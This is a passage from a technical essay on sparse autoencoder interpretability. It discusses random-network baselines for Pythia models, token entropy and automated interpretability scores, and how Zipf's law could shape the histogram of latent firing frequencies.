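That control still contains something other than noise. For layer 28 of Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues show examples for two latents from the noise version, and all five examples for each begin at the start of a text. The latents may be responding to position, which can affect the trained model's activations even when every token is noise. If a latent fired only on the first token of each stretch of text, its firing frequency would depend on the stretch length the experimenter chose.

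### Scores and token entropy, layer by layer

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and scored them by fuzzing. A language model (Llama-3.1-70B) first writes an explanation of the latent from passages where it fires. The model is then given passages with some tokens marked, and uses the explanation to judge which passages have the marks on tokens where the latent fired. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

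The trained and random networks had similar curves at every model size, and the noise control did far worse than either. In later layers, all the scores fell in Pythia-410M, and the trained network's scores fell noticeably in Pythia-6.9B. Detection, a second scoring method, showed the same pattern.

The reconstruction results were similar. Explained variance was often far lower for the noise control than for the other four versions, whose trends were alike. Heap and colleagues suggest that 32 latents can't capture much of Gaussian noise because it is the least structured input possible for a given mean and variance. They add that the noise should become less Gaussian, and so easier to reconstruct, as it passes through successive layers. Yet the control's reconstruction errors tended to rise with depth, while the other versions' errors fell. The control's errors may have risen only because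 its activations grew larger, since raw error grows with activation size.

A standard test of an autoencoder is to replace a network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and check how much of the network's ability to predict text survives. A random network has no such ability to lose, so Heap and colleagues treat this score as meaningful only for the trained version. The comparison between trained and random networks therefore has to do without the reconstruction measure most closely tied to what the network does.

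Token entropy separated the versions better. To compute it, Heap and colleagues take the passages where a latent fires most strongly and add up its activation on each vocabulary item. If $q_v$ is item $v$'s share of the total, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v$$

which is zero when all the strong activation falls on one item and grows as it spreads over more. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it stayed lower and did not rise with depth, so the latents in their last layers were about as simple as those in their first. The noise control had high entropy throughout, because its latents fire on words without regard to what they are.

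Most of these results appear only as curves, but an appendix gives exact values for two randomly chosen latents per layer in each version of Pythia-6.9B. Averaging them over the first four and last four layers studied gives:

| Version | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
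| Re-randomised, embeddings included | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Step-0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Each figure is an average of only eight latents, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful. The large differences agree with the published curves. In the later layers, the random networks score higher than the trained one, the same reversal that Bricken and colleagues found.

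In those layers the trained network also has the same average entropy as the noise control. A latent with high entropy may therefore respond to something abstract or to nothing in the text, and only the AUROC distinguishes the two cases. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against AUROC and found that only the trained network had latents that were high in both. This fits the appendix sample, where none of the 48 latents from the three random-weight versions has an entropy above 0.37, but nine of the trained network's 16 do.

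### Good scores for simple latents

Individual latents show why the average scores mislead. At layer 28 of the trained Pythia-6.9B, one latent's five printed examples all concern the company Procter & Gamble, as a person would see at once. The language model instead explained the latent as responding to short fragments of words, and this explanation scored 0.713. At the same layer of a random network, the language model explained a latent for the ampersand as "the ampersand symbol", which scored a perfect 1.000. The random network's latent scored higher because it is simpler and because the language model happened to miss the pattern in the trained network's latent.

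A latent can score well even if it fires on several unrelated words. The explanation for one latent at layer 12 of a fully re-randomised network lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", which few people would call a concept. It still scored 0.915, because a list of words is enough to predict where the latent fires.

In at least one case the explanation seems to be wrong. A latent at layer 16 of the same network has five printed examples that all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". The explanation describes polite expressions of gratitude, yet the score is 0.946. The explainer may have been given passages other than the five in print. It is also possible that the judge, which was given several marked passages at once, relied on the repeated letters rather than the explanation.

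The interpretability score is also insensitive to the autoencoder's quality. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained a deliberately poor autoencoder with only twice as many latents as the activation vector has entries and four active per token. It explained clearly less variance than the full-sized autoencoder, but its interpretability scores were similar to the full-sized autoencoder's on both trained and random networks. The poor autoencoder has 4,096 latents, so the average latent fires on one token in 1,024. The full-sized one has 131,072 latents with 32 active per token, so the average latent fires on one token in 4,096. A fourfold change in average firing frequency therefore made little difference to the interpretability score.

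On Pythia-160M, Heap and colleagues also varied the dictionary size from 16 to 128 times the width of the activation vector. This alone changes the average firing frequency eightfold, but the standard metrics stayed stable. Matching interpretability scores are therefore almost no evidence that two autoencoders have matching frequency histograms.

Heap and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the 70M and 410M experiments with longer training, on a billion tokens. But on Pythia-1B, autoencoders trained on only a million tokens reconstructed activations much less accurately, and their interpretability scores fell sharply in later layers. Heap and colleagues also used five random seeds on the 70M model to estimate the uncertainty.

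### Is a random network a fair comparison?

An autoencoder can recover tokens from a random network if each token has its own fixed vector and the layers above scramble those vectors without merging them. A latent for "record" in such a network detects the word "record", so a high interpretability score for it is correct. One could therefore accept all the results of the Pythia experiments and argue that they show only how much structure text contains.

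Zhong and Andreas (2024), cited by Heap and colleagues, found in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* that transformers have surprising abilities when only their embeddings are trained and every other weight stays random. Heap and colleagues point out that their own setting is very different. Their networks' embeddings are either random or learned for a different set of weights, so nothing has been adapted to the random layers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that random layers only pass tokens along.

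They reply that whether the objection holds depends on what the method is for. A technique meant to reveal the computations a model learned in training should give different results when the weights are randomized. A random network is therefore a fair null for the claim that the model learned something, but not for the claim that it is present in the activations. Many disagreements about the experiment depend on which of these claims a researcher uses an interpretability score to support. Researchers usually use the firing-frequency histogram to support the first, since they want to know about the model's features rather than the vocabulary of the text.

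Training can make a network's weights much larger or smaller, which affects how fast activations grow from layer to layer and how far each layer's output outweighs the original token vector. Heap and colleagues found that the re-randomised networks resembled the trained one more than the step-0 network did, especially in the total size of the latent activations in larger models. They suspect that the norms of the weights are responsible, which is why they designed the re-randomised networks to preserve those norms.

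Both controls are imperfect, because the step-0 network is an untrained model with the wrong scale, and the re-randomised network has weights of about the right scale in a combination that never occurred in training. Matching the scale of the weights also doesn't guarantee that the activations match. Among the printed examples for layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B, the strongest activation is 8 for a latent in the trained network, 13 at step-0 and 46 in the re-randomised network that kept its embeddings. These are single latents, so they are weak evidence, but differences this large are worth checking before treating the re-randomised networks as matched controls. They have less effect on firing frequency under TopK than their size suggests, because multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change which 32 latents are largest, provided the autoencoder's biases scale too.

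Another objection is that the experiment exposes a weakness in automated interpretability scoring rather than in SAEs, since single-token latents are the easiest to explain and random networks produce many of them. Heap and colleagues' data largely support this. In the random networks, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens had worse explanations. That relationship was weaker in the trained network, because some latents fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations. One of these, at layer 20, fires on the names of actresses such as Angelina Jolie and Lena Dunham, and has an entropy of 0.639 and an AUROC of 0.900.

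I think this complaint is right about the average score, but it doesn't justify the way people use that score. Many researchers have reported high average interpretability as evidence that an autoencoder found a model's features. That evidence is weak, whatever else the autoencoder has found, if a random network can produce the same average with latents that only detect particular words.

The noise control removes the identity of every token, so it was bound to score at chance on any test that relies on text. Heap and colleagues observe that random networks are much closer to trained ones than to this control, but this doesn't show that training matters little. The distance from chance to the random network's score shows how much an autoencoder's score benefits from token identity, and it doesn't show how much of the remainder is learned.

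The authors have become more careful about their claim. In an early version of the paper, they suggested that SAEs give "limited insights into the computational structure learned by the underlying model". In the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, they claim that average interpretability scores don't establish that SAEs capture anything in trained transformers beyond what random ones contain, and they say they are not claiming that SAEs fail to do so. They also qualify the result with "in many settings", acknowledge that they tested one family of models on one dataset with one default explainer model, and call the entropy analysis preliminary. In the ICLR abstract, they recommend running randomised baselines routinely and developing measures of how abstract a latent is.

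### A control where training clearly mattered

The choice of measure can reverse the result. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, studied language models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. Board games have an advantage over ordinary text because the state of the board is known exactly at each move, so a researcher can check whether latents correspond to facts such as which piece stands on a given square, without asking a language model for an explanation. Heap and colleagues report that autoencoders on the trained models did clearly better than those on versions with random weights.

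This can be reconciled with the Pythia results. The record of a game lists moves, not positions, so a network has to combine the whole history of moves according to the rules of the game to work out where every piece is. Random weights don't do this well. A latent that only recognises the latest move can score perfectly on fuzzing but do badly on a test about the board.

The result can't be applied directly to language models, however, because the researchers chose the board's properties in advance, and nobody has a comparable list for English text. It supports the view that autoencoders can find learned structure when it exists, but it doesn't measure what fraction of a language model's latents reflect such structure. We would need that fraction to interpret a histogram of their firing frequencies.

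### The missing histogram

Neither Bricken and colleagues nor Heap and colleagues print a frequency histogram for a random network. The histograms in the 2023 appendix come from autoencoders on one of the trained transformers. No later paper seems to print one for a random language model either, though a figure in an appendix would be easy to overlook. These studies therefore lack the most direct test of how much the histogram depends on learning, and frequencies in random networks have to be inferred from other measurements.

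Only the average firing frequency is known, because TopK fixes it at L0 divided by the dictionary width. For Pythia-70M, the average latent fires on one token in 1,024 in all five versions of the network. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which doesn't fix L0, so even the average could have changed when they shuffled the weights.

Token entropy doesn't determine the shape of the firing frequency histogram. In one random Pythia-6.9B, a latent at layer 24 responds to the word "vegetables", and in another, a latent at layer 28 responds to the ampersand. Both have an entropy of zero, but the ampersand is presumably much more common in web text, so the two latents probably belong in different bars of the histogram. Entropy is also computed from the passages where a latent fires most strongly, whereas firing frequency counts every activation above zero. A latent that responds strongly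 to one word and faintly to thousands of others could therefore have low entropy and a high firing frequency.

Interpretability scores don't show how often a latent fires, because the test examples aren't a random sample of text. In a random sample, a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would almost never fire, and there would be nothing to predict. Bricken and colleagues therefore drew half of their test examples from passages where the latent is known to fire. They also tried importance scoring, which corrects for this by giving each example the weight it would have in random text. Many latents then scored close to zero, because they typically fired on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, so nearly all the weight went to passages where they don't fire. They plotted these scores only for the trained network's latents and neurons, so the shuffled network's latents can't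 be compared on this measure.

Two networks could also differ in their number of very rare latents without anyone noticing. In the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. Their analyses excluded both groups, which made up 11% of the dictionary. If shuffling the weights doubled or halved the number of such latents, the left side of the histogram would change, but scores that exclude those latents would stay the same.

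The missing histogram of firing frequencies should take little compute to produce. Heap and colleagues estimate that all their final experiments took about 435 hours on a single GPU, most of it for the largest model. Once the autoencoders are trained, the histogram needs only one more pass over some text. Ten million tokens would be plenty for the middle of the histogram, although the rarest latents would need a much larger sample.

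## Why would an untrained network produce latents with word-like frequencies?

In the random versions of Pythia, Heap and colleagues found many latents that respond to a single word or word fragment. If such a latent fires on every occurrence of its word and on nothing else, its firing frequency is the word's frequency. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so we can calculate the firing-frequency histogram expected for a random network. The frequencies would span several factors of ten, even though the network had learned nothing.

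### How a random network keeps track of words

A language model looks up each token's embedding in the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each item in the vocabulary. In an untrained model the rows are random but fixed, so the word "tasks" gets the same vector wherever it appears. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 items, and each row has 4,096 entries in the 6.9-billion-parameter version. Two random rows of that length are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of 0.016.

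If $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the row for item $v$, the vector at one position in the text is

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{v} a_v \mathbf{e}_v$$

where $a_v$ is 1 for the token at that position and 0 for all the others. This has the same form as the superposition hypothesis, with 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions and exactly one active at a time. So a random embedding puts text into superposition before the network computes anything, and the features are the vocabulary items.

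Each layer then adds the outputs of attention and of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. The MLP always gives the same output for the same input. In a network made only of MLPs, a token would therefore have the same vector after the last layer everywhere it appeared, though that vector would differ from its embedding.

Attention complicates this by adding a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions, which changes with the context. But random attention weights don't favor relevant words, and the average of many nearly perpendicular vectors is short. For a hundred such vectors of length 1, the unweighted average has a length of about 0.1. Common words don't cancel because they recur in every context, but their contribution is about the same everywhere, so the autoencoder's bias can absorb most of it. The rest of the activation has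 a large part that depends on the token and a smaller part that depends on the context.

*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) compares a trained model's activation at the end of a passage with its activation when it reads only the passage's last token. The two had a high cosine similarity in every model and layer tested, and the last token was often nearly the best match of any token. If the current token dominates the activation even after attention has learned to bring in context, it probably also dominates when attention is random, though Dooms and Wilhelm didn't test random networks.

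An example from Heap and colleagues also weakly supports the idea that a word's vector in a randomised network depends little on context. At layer 24 of a Pythia-6.9B with re-randomised layers, one latent's three top activations are all on the word "tasks", with values of 130, 129 and 128, although two of the passages are about a cryptocurrency and the third is about mitochondria. Nearly context-free vectors would produce such similar values, but the top few activations of any common word will tend to be close together.

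Finally, suppose an autoencoder latent's encoder vector points along the fixed vector for "tasks". The activation's projection onto the encoder vector is large when the token is "tasks" and small for nearly every other token, so a threshold between the two makes the latent a detector for that word. The decoder can then reproduce most of the activation from this one latent, which keeps the sparsity penalty close to the lowest possible for reconstructing it.

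### Zipf's law on a logarithmic axis

Zipf's law states that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank when words are sorted from most to least common. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Based on the count for "the", the law gives about 34,990 for "of", which is close, and 23,320 for "and", which is rather low. A latent for "the" would fire on about 7% of the words in this corpus.

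More generally, let the frequency of the item at rank $r$ be

$$f(r) = C\,r^{-a}$$

where $a$ is close to 1 and $C$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. An item has a frequency of at least $f$ if its rank is no greater than $(C/f)^{1/a}$, so that is also the number of such items. A histogram bar that runs from $f$ to $bf$ contains the difference between two of these counts:

$$n(f) = \left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{1/a} - \left(\frac{C}{bf}\right)^{1/a} = \left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{1/a}\left(1 - b^{-1/a}\right) \propto f^{-1/a}$$

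With $a = 1$ and one bar per factor of ten, each bar should hold ten times as many latents as the bar to its right. For a vocabulary of 50,000 items, $C$ is 0.088, and one latent per item gives:

| Firing frequency | Ranks of the tokens | Number of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1–8 | 8 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 9–87 | 79 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 88–877 | 790 |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 878–8,774 | 7,897 |
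| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 8,775–50,000 | 41,226 |

This histogram rises steadily towards the rare end, with no peak in the middle. One bar at that end contains 82% of the latents. The histogram then stops because the rarest item in the vocabulary occurs once in about 570,000 tokens.

On a linear frequency axis, the number of words with frequency $f$ falls roughly as $f^{-2}$, which the review *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) calls the inverse Zipf's law. On a logarithmic axis, each histogram bar covers a range of frequencies proportional to $f$, so the number of words per bar falls roughly as $f^{-1}$.

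Language models read tokens rather than words, and Zipf's law holds only approximately for tokens. Most models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) found that token frequencies move towards a Zipf exponent of 1 as the number of merges grows. The fit is best at middle ranks. The few most common words occur more often than the law predicts, and the frequencies of the rarest words scatter because of sampling. *Pragmatic Constraint on Distributional Semantics* (2022) reports that the curve bends at very large vocabularies, where it looks like two Zipf's laws joined together. That would give the histogram two slopes. The slope also depends on the exponent $a$. With $a = 0.8$, each bar would be about 18 times as tall as its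 neighbour to the right, and with $a = 1.2$, about 7 times.

Even meaningless text can follow Zipf's law. Berman and Stapleton cite a known result that when characters are typed at random with equal probability, the Zipf exponent is $\ln(V+1)/\ln V$, where $V$ is the number of letters in the alphabet. For 26 letters, the exponent is 1.01. A histogram with a Zipf slope is therefore poor evidence that the latents represent concepts.

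All of this remains a prediction until someone plots the histogram of a random language model.

### The other 31 latents

Single-token latents can't fully explain the frequencies in the autoencoders that Heap and colleagues trained, because these autoencoders keep 32 latents active on every token. The firing frequencies of all the latents therefore add up to 32. A complete set of single-token latents would contribute only 1 to that sum, since exactly one of them fires at each position. The other 31 firings per token, 97% of the total, must come from other latents.

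Suppose first that the extra latents also depend only on the current token, so that each vocabulary item always switches on the same 32 latents. The dictionary for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 latents, so the average latent would fire on about six items. A latent's frequency would be the sum of its items' frequencies, which usually depends mostly on the most common item. The right side of the histogram would therefore keep its Zipf slope, but the left side would not. Even the six rarest items in the table have a combined frequency just above 0.00001, so if every latent fired on exactly six items, the tallest bar in the table would be empty and the histogram would peak in the next bar.

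A latent in one of the random networks responded to "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", which fits this version. Alternatively, the extra latents may respond to context, such as words a few positions back. Their frequencies would then depend on how random attention mixes those words, which token counts alone don't determine.

Autoencoders may also fail to learn latents for rare tokens, because reconstructing a token that seldom occurs reduces the training loss less. The rarest of 50,000 items would occur only about 175 times in the 100 million tokens on which Heap and colleagues trained. Data on trained models suggest that rare tokens do get fewer latents. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted single-token latents in public autoencoders for six language models. They found that 66.5% respond to tokens between ranks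 1,000 and 10,000, whereas the share would be 18% with one latent per vocabulary item. Those ranks correspond to frequencies between about 0.00009 and 0.000009, so a histogram of these latents should have a hump there and not a wall at the left edge. Cho and colleagues also rejected a simple rule in which the number of latents is proportional to token frequency.

Under one strict definition, single-token latents are rare. GPT-2 Small has 364 of them among 294,912 latents, and 91% of those 364 are in the first layer. To qualify, a latent must have at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations on one word, the word must be complete, and the second-strongest activation must be at least 30% lower than the strongest. Dropping only the complete-word requirement raises the count to 4,227. Taken literally, the 30% gap would also exclude the "tasks" latent from the random Pythia, because its top activations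 are 130 and 129. These figures therefore probably understate how many latents follow one token, and they come from trained networks.

A looser test gives a very different result. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that about 24% of the latents in one autoencoder for GPT-2 didn't activate on any single token read alone. The other 76% did, so token identity alone can activate most of the dictionary, though this doesn't make those latents single-token latents. An earlier post on *Tokenized SAEs* attributes this sensitivity to single tokens to an imbalance in the training data, where the most common short sequences can outnumber others by more than a million to one.

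### Trained latents also look Zipfian

The closest measurement to the predicted curve comes from trained GPT-2 autoencoders. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) ranks their latents by firing frequency and fits

$$f(i) \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

where $i$ is the latent's rank. The best fit has $\alpha \approx 1.0$ and $\beta \approx 6.8$, with an $R^2$ of 0.982, or 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. For English words, the paper gives $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2.7$. Beyond rank 20,000 the latents fire less often than the curve predicts.

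The offset $\beta$ flattens the frequency curve for the most common latents. Without it, the top latent would fire ten times as often as the tenth, but with $\beta = 6.8$ it fires only 2.2 times as often. Some flattening is unavoidable when L0 is large, because no latent can fire on more than 100% of tokens. If all 262,144 latents in the Pythia dictionary followed a pure Zipf's law with an L0 of 32, the top latent would have to fire on 245% of them. The offset may therefore be larger for latents than for words for reasons unrelated to language.

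The agreement supports the token explanation but is a weak test of it, because sorting any set of frequencies produces a smoothly falling curve, which makes a high $R^2$ easy to obtain. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation* doesn't compare latents with token counts, and it also offers other explanations. One is that features, like words, are units of meaning and obey the same law for the same reason. Another is that the autoencoder's training makes the frequencies unequal, because latents that happen to fire often at the start receive more of the training signal, improve faster and fire more. This could happen with activations from any network.

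There is some evidence that unequal frequencies are useful and not just a side effect. An autoencoder whose latents were all forced to fire equally often preserved over 10% less of the language model's performance than one whose limits on firing frequency followed a Zipf curve. An autoencoder trained on a random network might also do better with unequal frequencies if the network's activations reflect token counts.

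### Heap and colleagues' toy models

Heap and colleagues consider two reasons why the activations of random networks look so sparse. Text may already be sparse, and random layers may simply preserve that structure. Or random layers may increase the sparsity, or even create it from dense inputs. To see whether either explanation is plausible, the researchers built small artificial examples.

Their argument for preservation is linear algebra. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be a list of sparse feature values, $\mathbf{D}$ a matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ a little Gaussian noise. Then

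$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Multiplying by a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives the features new directions, the columns of $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D}$, but does not change $\mathbf{z}$. The result is still a sparse mixture, and each feature is active on the same samples as before, so its frequency stays the same.

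This applies directly to a random embedding, where $\mathbf{D}$ is the embedding matrix, $\mathbf{z}$ has a single 1 at the current token, and the feature frequencies are the token frequencies. The argument requires $\mathbf{W}$ to keep the directions apart, but a large random matrix does that well. With 4,096 outputs, such a matrix typically changes the cosine between two directions by less than 0.02.

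To test a nonlinear network, Heap and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of three features, mixed them into two dimensions with a random matrix, and passed the result through an untrained two-layer MLP with eight hidden units. The feature values came from a Lomax distribution, in which the probability of exceeding $t$ is $1/(1+t)$. Half the values exceed 1 and one in a hundred exceeds 99, so one feature is often far larger than the others. Plotted in two dimensions, the samples form one arm for each feature.

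The arms were still visible after the MLP, and fewer points lay between them. The network's design partly explains this. Its hidden units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without biases, doubling the input to such a network doubles its output. Each arm is a straight ray from the origin, so the network turns it into another straight ray. The thinning between the arms suggests that the random MLP made the data sparser, but the plot shows only one random draw. Lomax values are also never exactly zero, so the example has no feature frequencies to preserve.

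The larger experiment used Sharkey and colleagues' recipe for artificial data, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active per sample. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on this data and on the output of an untrained two-layer MLP given the data as input. They did the same with Gaussian noise of matching mean and standard deviation. Because the true features of the MLP's output are unknown, they measured how sparse an autoencoder could be at each level of explained variance, as a proxy for superposition.

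Before the MLP, autoencoders reconstructed the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise, but after it, only slightly more sparsely. Heap and colleagues take this to suggest that a random MLP makes its output fairly sparse whatever the input.

That is evidence that the MLP adds structure, but it fits poorly with the MLP preserving structure from its input. If the MLP had preserved the difference between sparse data and noise, the two outputs should have remained far apart. The gain in sparsity also needn't involve anything like features. ReLU units never output negative numbers, so their average output isn't zero. For zero-mean Gaussian input and no biases, a constant vector accounts for about a third of the average squared length of the MLP's output. These autoencoders have no decoder bias, but a single always-on latent could supply that constant with little loss of sparsity.

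Finally, Heap and colleagues tried word vectors from GloVe, a method that learns one vector per word from the words that appear near it. They trained autoencoders on 400,000 of these vectors, on Gaussian controls, and on both after passing them through a random MLP. The autoencoders reconstructed the GloVe vectors more sparsely than the Gaussian controls, though the gap was smaller than for the artificial data. The MLP made both kinds of vectors easier to reconstruct sparsely.

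Each word appears once in the GloVe data, however common it is in text, so a latent for "the" and one for "mitochondria" would both fire on one sample in 400,000. The experiment therefore tests whether word vectors are in superposition with one another, but leaves out the unequal token counts that a frequency histogram would reflect. GloVe vectors are also learned, whereas a random embedding consists of Gaussian vectors and so resembles the experiment's control more than its real data. A random embedding can still produce single-token latents because text repeats each vector thousands of times.

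### Preserving structure or adding it

Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and left open which one matters more in random transformers. Their toy MLPs can't settle this because they contain no attention and their output replaces the input, whereas a transformer layer adds its output to its input. This keeps the token's original vector in the sum, which should favour preservation more than the toy experiments do.

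The frequency histogram could distinguish between the two explanations, which reconstruction scores can't do. If random layers preserve the structure of text, latent frequencies should follow token counts and change when the text changes. For example, a latent for "tasks" should fire ten times as often on text where the word is ten times as common. If the layers create their own structure, the histogram should keep much the same shape for any input, including noise.

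### Shuffled text, fresh noise and matched noise

Researchers can test the token explanation by removing one property of the input at a time. For an autoencoder trained on a random network, it implies the following:

| Input | What survives | Expected histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled word order | Token counts and a fixed vector per token | Almost the same as for ordinary text |
| Fresh noise for each token | The network and the positions of the tokens | No relation to token counts |
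| Gaussian activations with matched covariance | Mean, variances and correlations of the activations | A width that depends on how unevenly variance is spread over directions |

Shuffling, the mildest of these, changes only the order of the words. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026), a study of how meaning clusters over the course of a text, notes that shuffling preserves the exact word counts, the covariance of the embeddings and the distribution of values along each direction. An autoencoder that looks at one position at a time must therefore give exactly the same histogram at the embedding layer before and after shuffling. In deeper layers, any difference comes from context, which should matter little in a random network and more in a trained one.

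The result would also depend on whether the experimenter shuffles the text before or after training the autoencoder. Running an existing autoencoder on shuffled text shows which of its latents require the original order. The proper null for the histogram is a new autoencoder trained on shuffled text, because its latents form without any order to learn from.

Only the weaker test closely resembles a published experiment. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) shuffled words within sentences and checked whether the same latents of trained models remained associated with each language. In Llama-3.2-1B, the sets of latents for Chinese, Japanese and Thai stayed highly stable, while those for several languages in the Latin script overlapped somewhat less. This suggests that many language latents depend on which characters and words are present, not on word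 order. The comparison between scripts may be misleading, though, because Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so a shuffle that splits sentences at spaces would barely change them. The experiment also compared which latents were selected for each language, not how often they fired, so a latent could stay in its group while its firing frequency doubled.

Fresh noise removes more structure, because a word no longer has its own vector. Heap and colleagues fed such noise only to a trained Pythia, but a test relevant to the toy models would feed it to a random transformer. If random layers add structure by themselves, an autoencoder should reconstruct the resulting activations well too. Under TopK, noise that stayed isotropic would give a narrow spike in the distribution of firing frequencies, so any greater width would come from the layers.

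Matched Gaussian noise replaces the activations themselves, so it needs no network once the experimenter has measured their mean and covariance. The noise still partly reflects token counts. In a random embedding, a token that makes up 7% of the text adds far more variance along its own direction than the average direction has. But with 4,096 dimensions, only the few hundred most common tokens add enough variance to stand out clearly. Even for these tokens, the noise varies smoothly along the token's direction, while the real activation jumps when the token is present, so the noise can't reproduce how often the token occurs.

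Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran this control on two image models, SigLIP and DINOv2. Image models have patches instead of words, so the result says nothing about Zipf's law, but it does show how much the average firing frequency can depend on structure beyond the covariance. The autoencoders used an L1 penalty of fixed strength, so L0 could differ between them:

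| Model and dictionary width | Activations | Active latents per patch | Average firing frequency | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 6,144 | Real | 223 | 3.6% | 0.096 |
| SigLIP, 6,144 | Matched Gaussian | 819 | 13.3% | 0.106 |
| DINOv2, 3,072 | Real | 76 | 2.5% | 0.045 |
| DINOv2, 3,072 | Matched Gaussian | 376 | 12.2% | 0.074 |

On noise, the average latent fired four to five times as often, and the reconstruction was still worse. Training on real activations with the decoder frozen at random directions had much the same effect on L0, which rose to 929 and 389. So the histogram's position on the frequency axis depended on something in the real activations that second-order statistics miss. Li reports L0 but not the individual frequencies, so the histograms might also differ in shape, or they might only be shifted. These autoencoders are also much denser than those usually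 used for language models.

No study appears to have trained an autoencoder on the activations of shuffled text and plotted its firing frequencies, for a random network or a trained one. A sharper test would feed a random network tokens drawn with equal probability from the whole vocabulary, so that each token keeps its fixed vector but "the" becomes as rare as "mitochondria". If single-token latents produce the histogram, it should collapse to a spike near one in 50,000. If it stays several orders of magnitude wide, the width comes from the random layers or the autoencoder rather than from Zipf's law.

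## Which true features are found when their frequencies are planted?

Researchers have no complete list of the true features in any real language model, but they can make one for artificial activations. They choose the features, give each one a firing probability (its planted frequency), train an autoencoder on the resulting vectors, and check which features its latents match. In most of these experiments, autoencoders find common features more reliably than rare ones. The share of features found varies across experiments from nearly all to nearly none.

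### Building activations from known features

Nearly all the experiments build their data in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i} b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

The experimenter draws each direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ at random and scales it to length 1. For every sample, $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. The magnitude $c_i$ is a random positive number, here drawn from a log-normal distribution centred near 1. Like the firing frequencies of latents, the probabilities $p_i$ add up to L0, here the average number of features active per sample. The autoencoder receives only $\mathbf{x}$.

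To measure recovery, Korznikov and colleagues take each true feature and find the latent whose decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_j$ has the highest cosine similarity to it:

$$\text{Recovery}(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

A perfect match scores 1, but chance alone gives a score above 0. By calculation, the best match among 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.35. In 20 dimensions, the best match among 800 random candidates has an absolute cosine of about 0.67. A score well above chance in one experiment can therefore be close to chance in another.

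### The histogram each rule plants

The probabilities $p_i$ are the true frequency histogram, and researchers have used four main rules to set them:

| Planting rule | Firing probability of feature $i$ | Histogram on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same for every feature | One spike |
| Log-uniform | $\log p_i$ spread evenly over a range | Flat |
| Exponential decay | Proportional to $\lambda^i$, with $\lambda$ just below 1 | Flat |
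| Zipfian | Proportional to $1/i^{a}$ | Rises towards the rare end |

Exponential decay and the log-uniform rule give the same shape because the logarithm of $\lambda^i$ is $i \log \lambda$, so on a log-frequency axis each feature sits the same distance to the left of the one before. With $\lambda = 0.99$, every factor of ten in frequency contains 229 features.

Korznikov and colleagues planted log-uniform frequencies, which are long-tailed but do not follow a power law. Their 3,200 features are spread evenly, at about 744 per factor of ten, whereas for token counts under Zipf's law the number per factor of ten rises steeply towards the rare end.

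The difference matters because it changes how much of the total activity comes from rare features. Under Zipf's law, each bar has ten times as many features as the bar to its right, but each feature fires a tenth as often, so the two bars contribute the same number of firings. Under the log-uniform rule, each bar contributes a tenth as many firings as the bar to its right. In the 50,000-item vocabulary used earlier to predict a random network's histogram, the rarest 82% of items make up about 15% of all tokens. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the rarest 82% of features account for about 17% of firings, but the rarest half account for only 0.7%.

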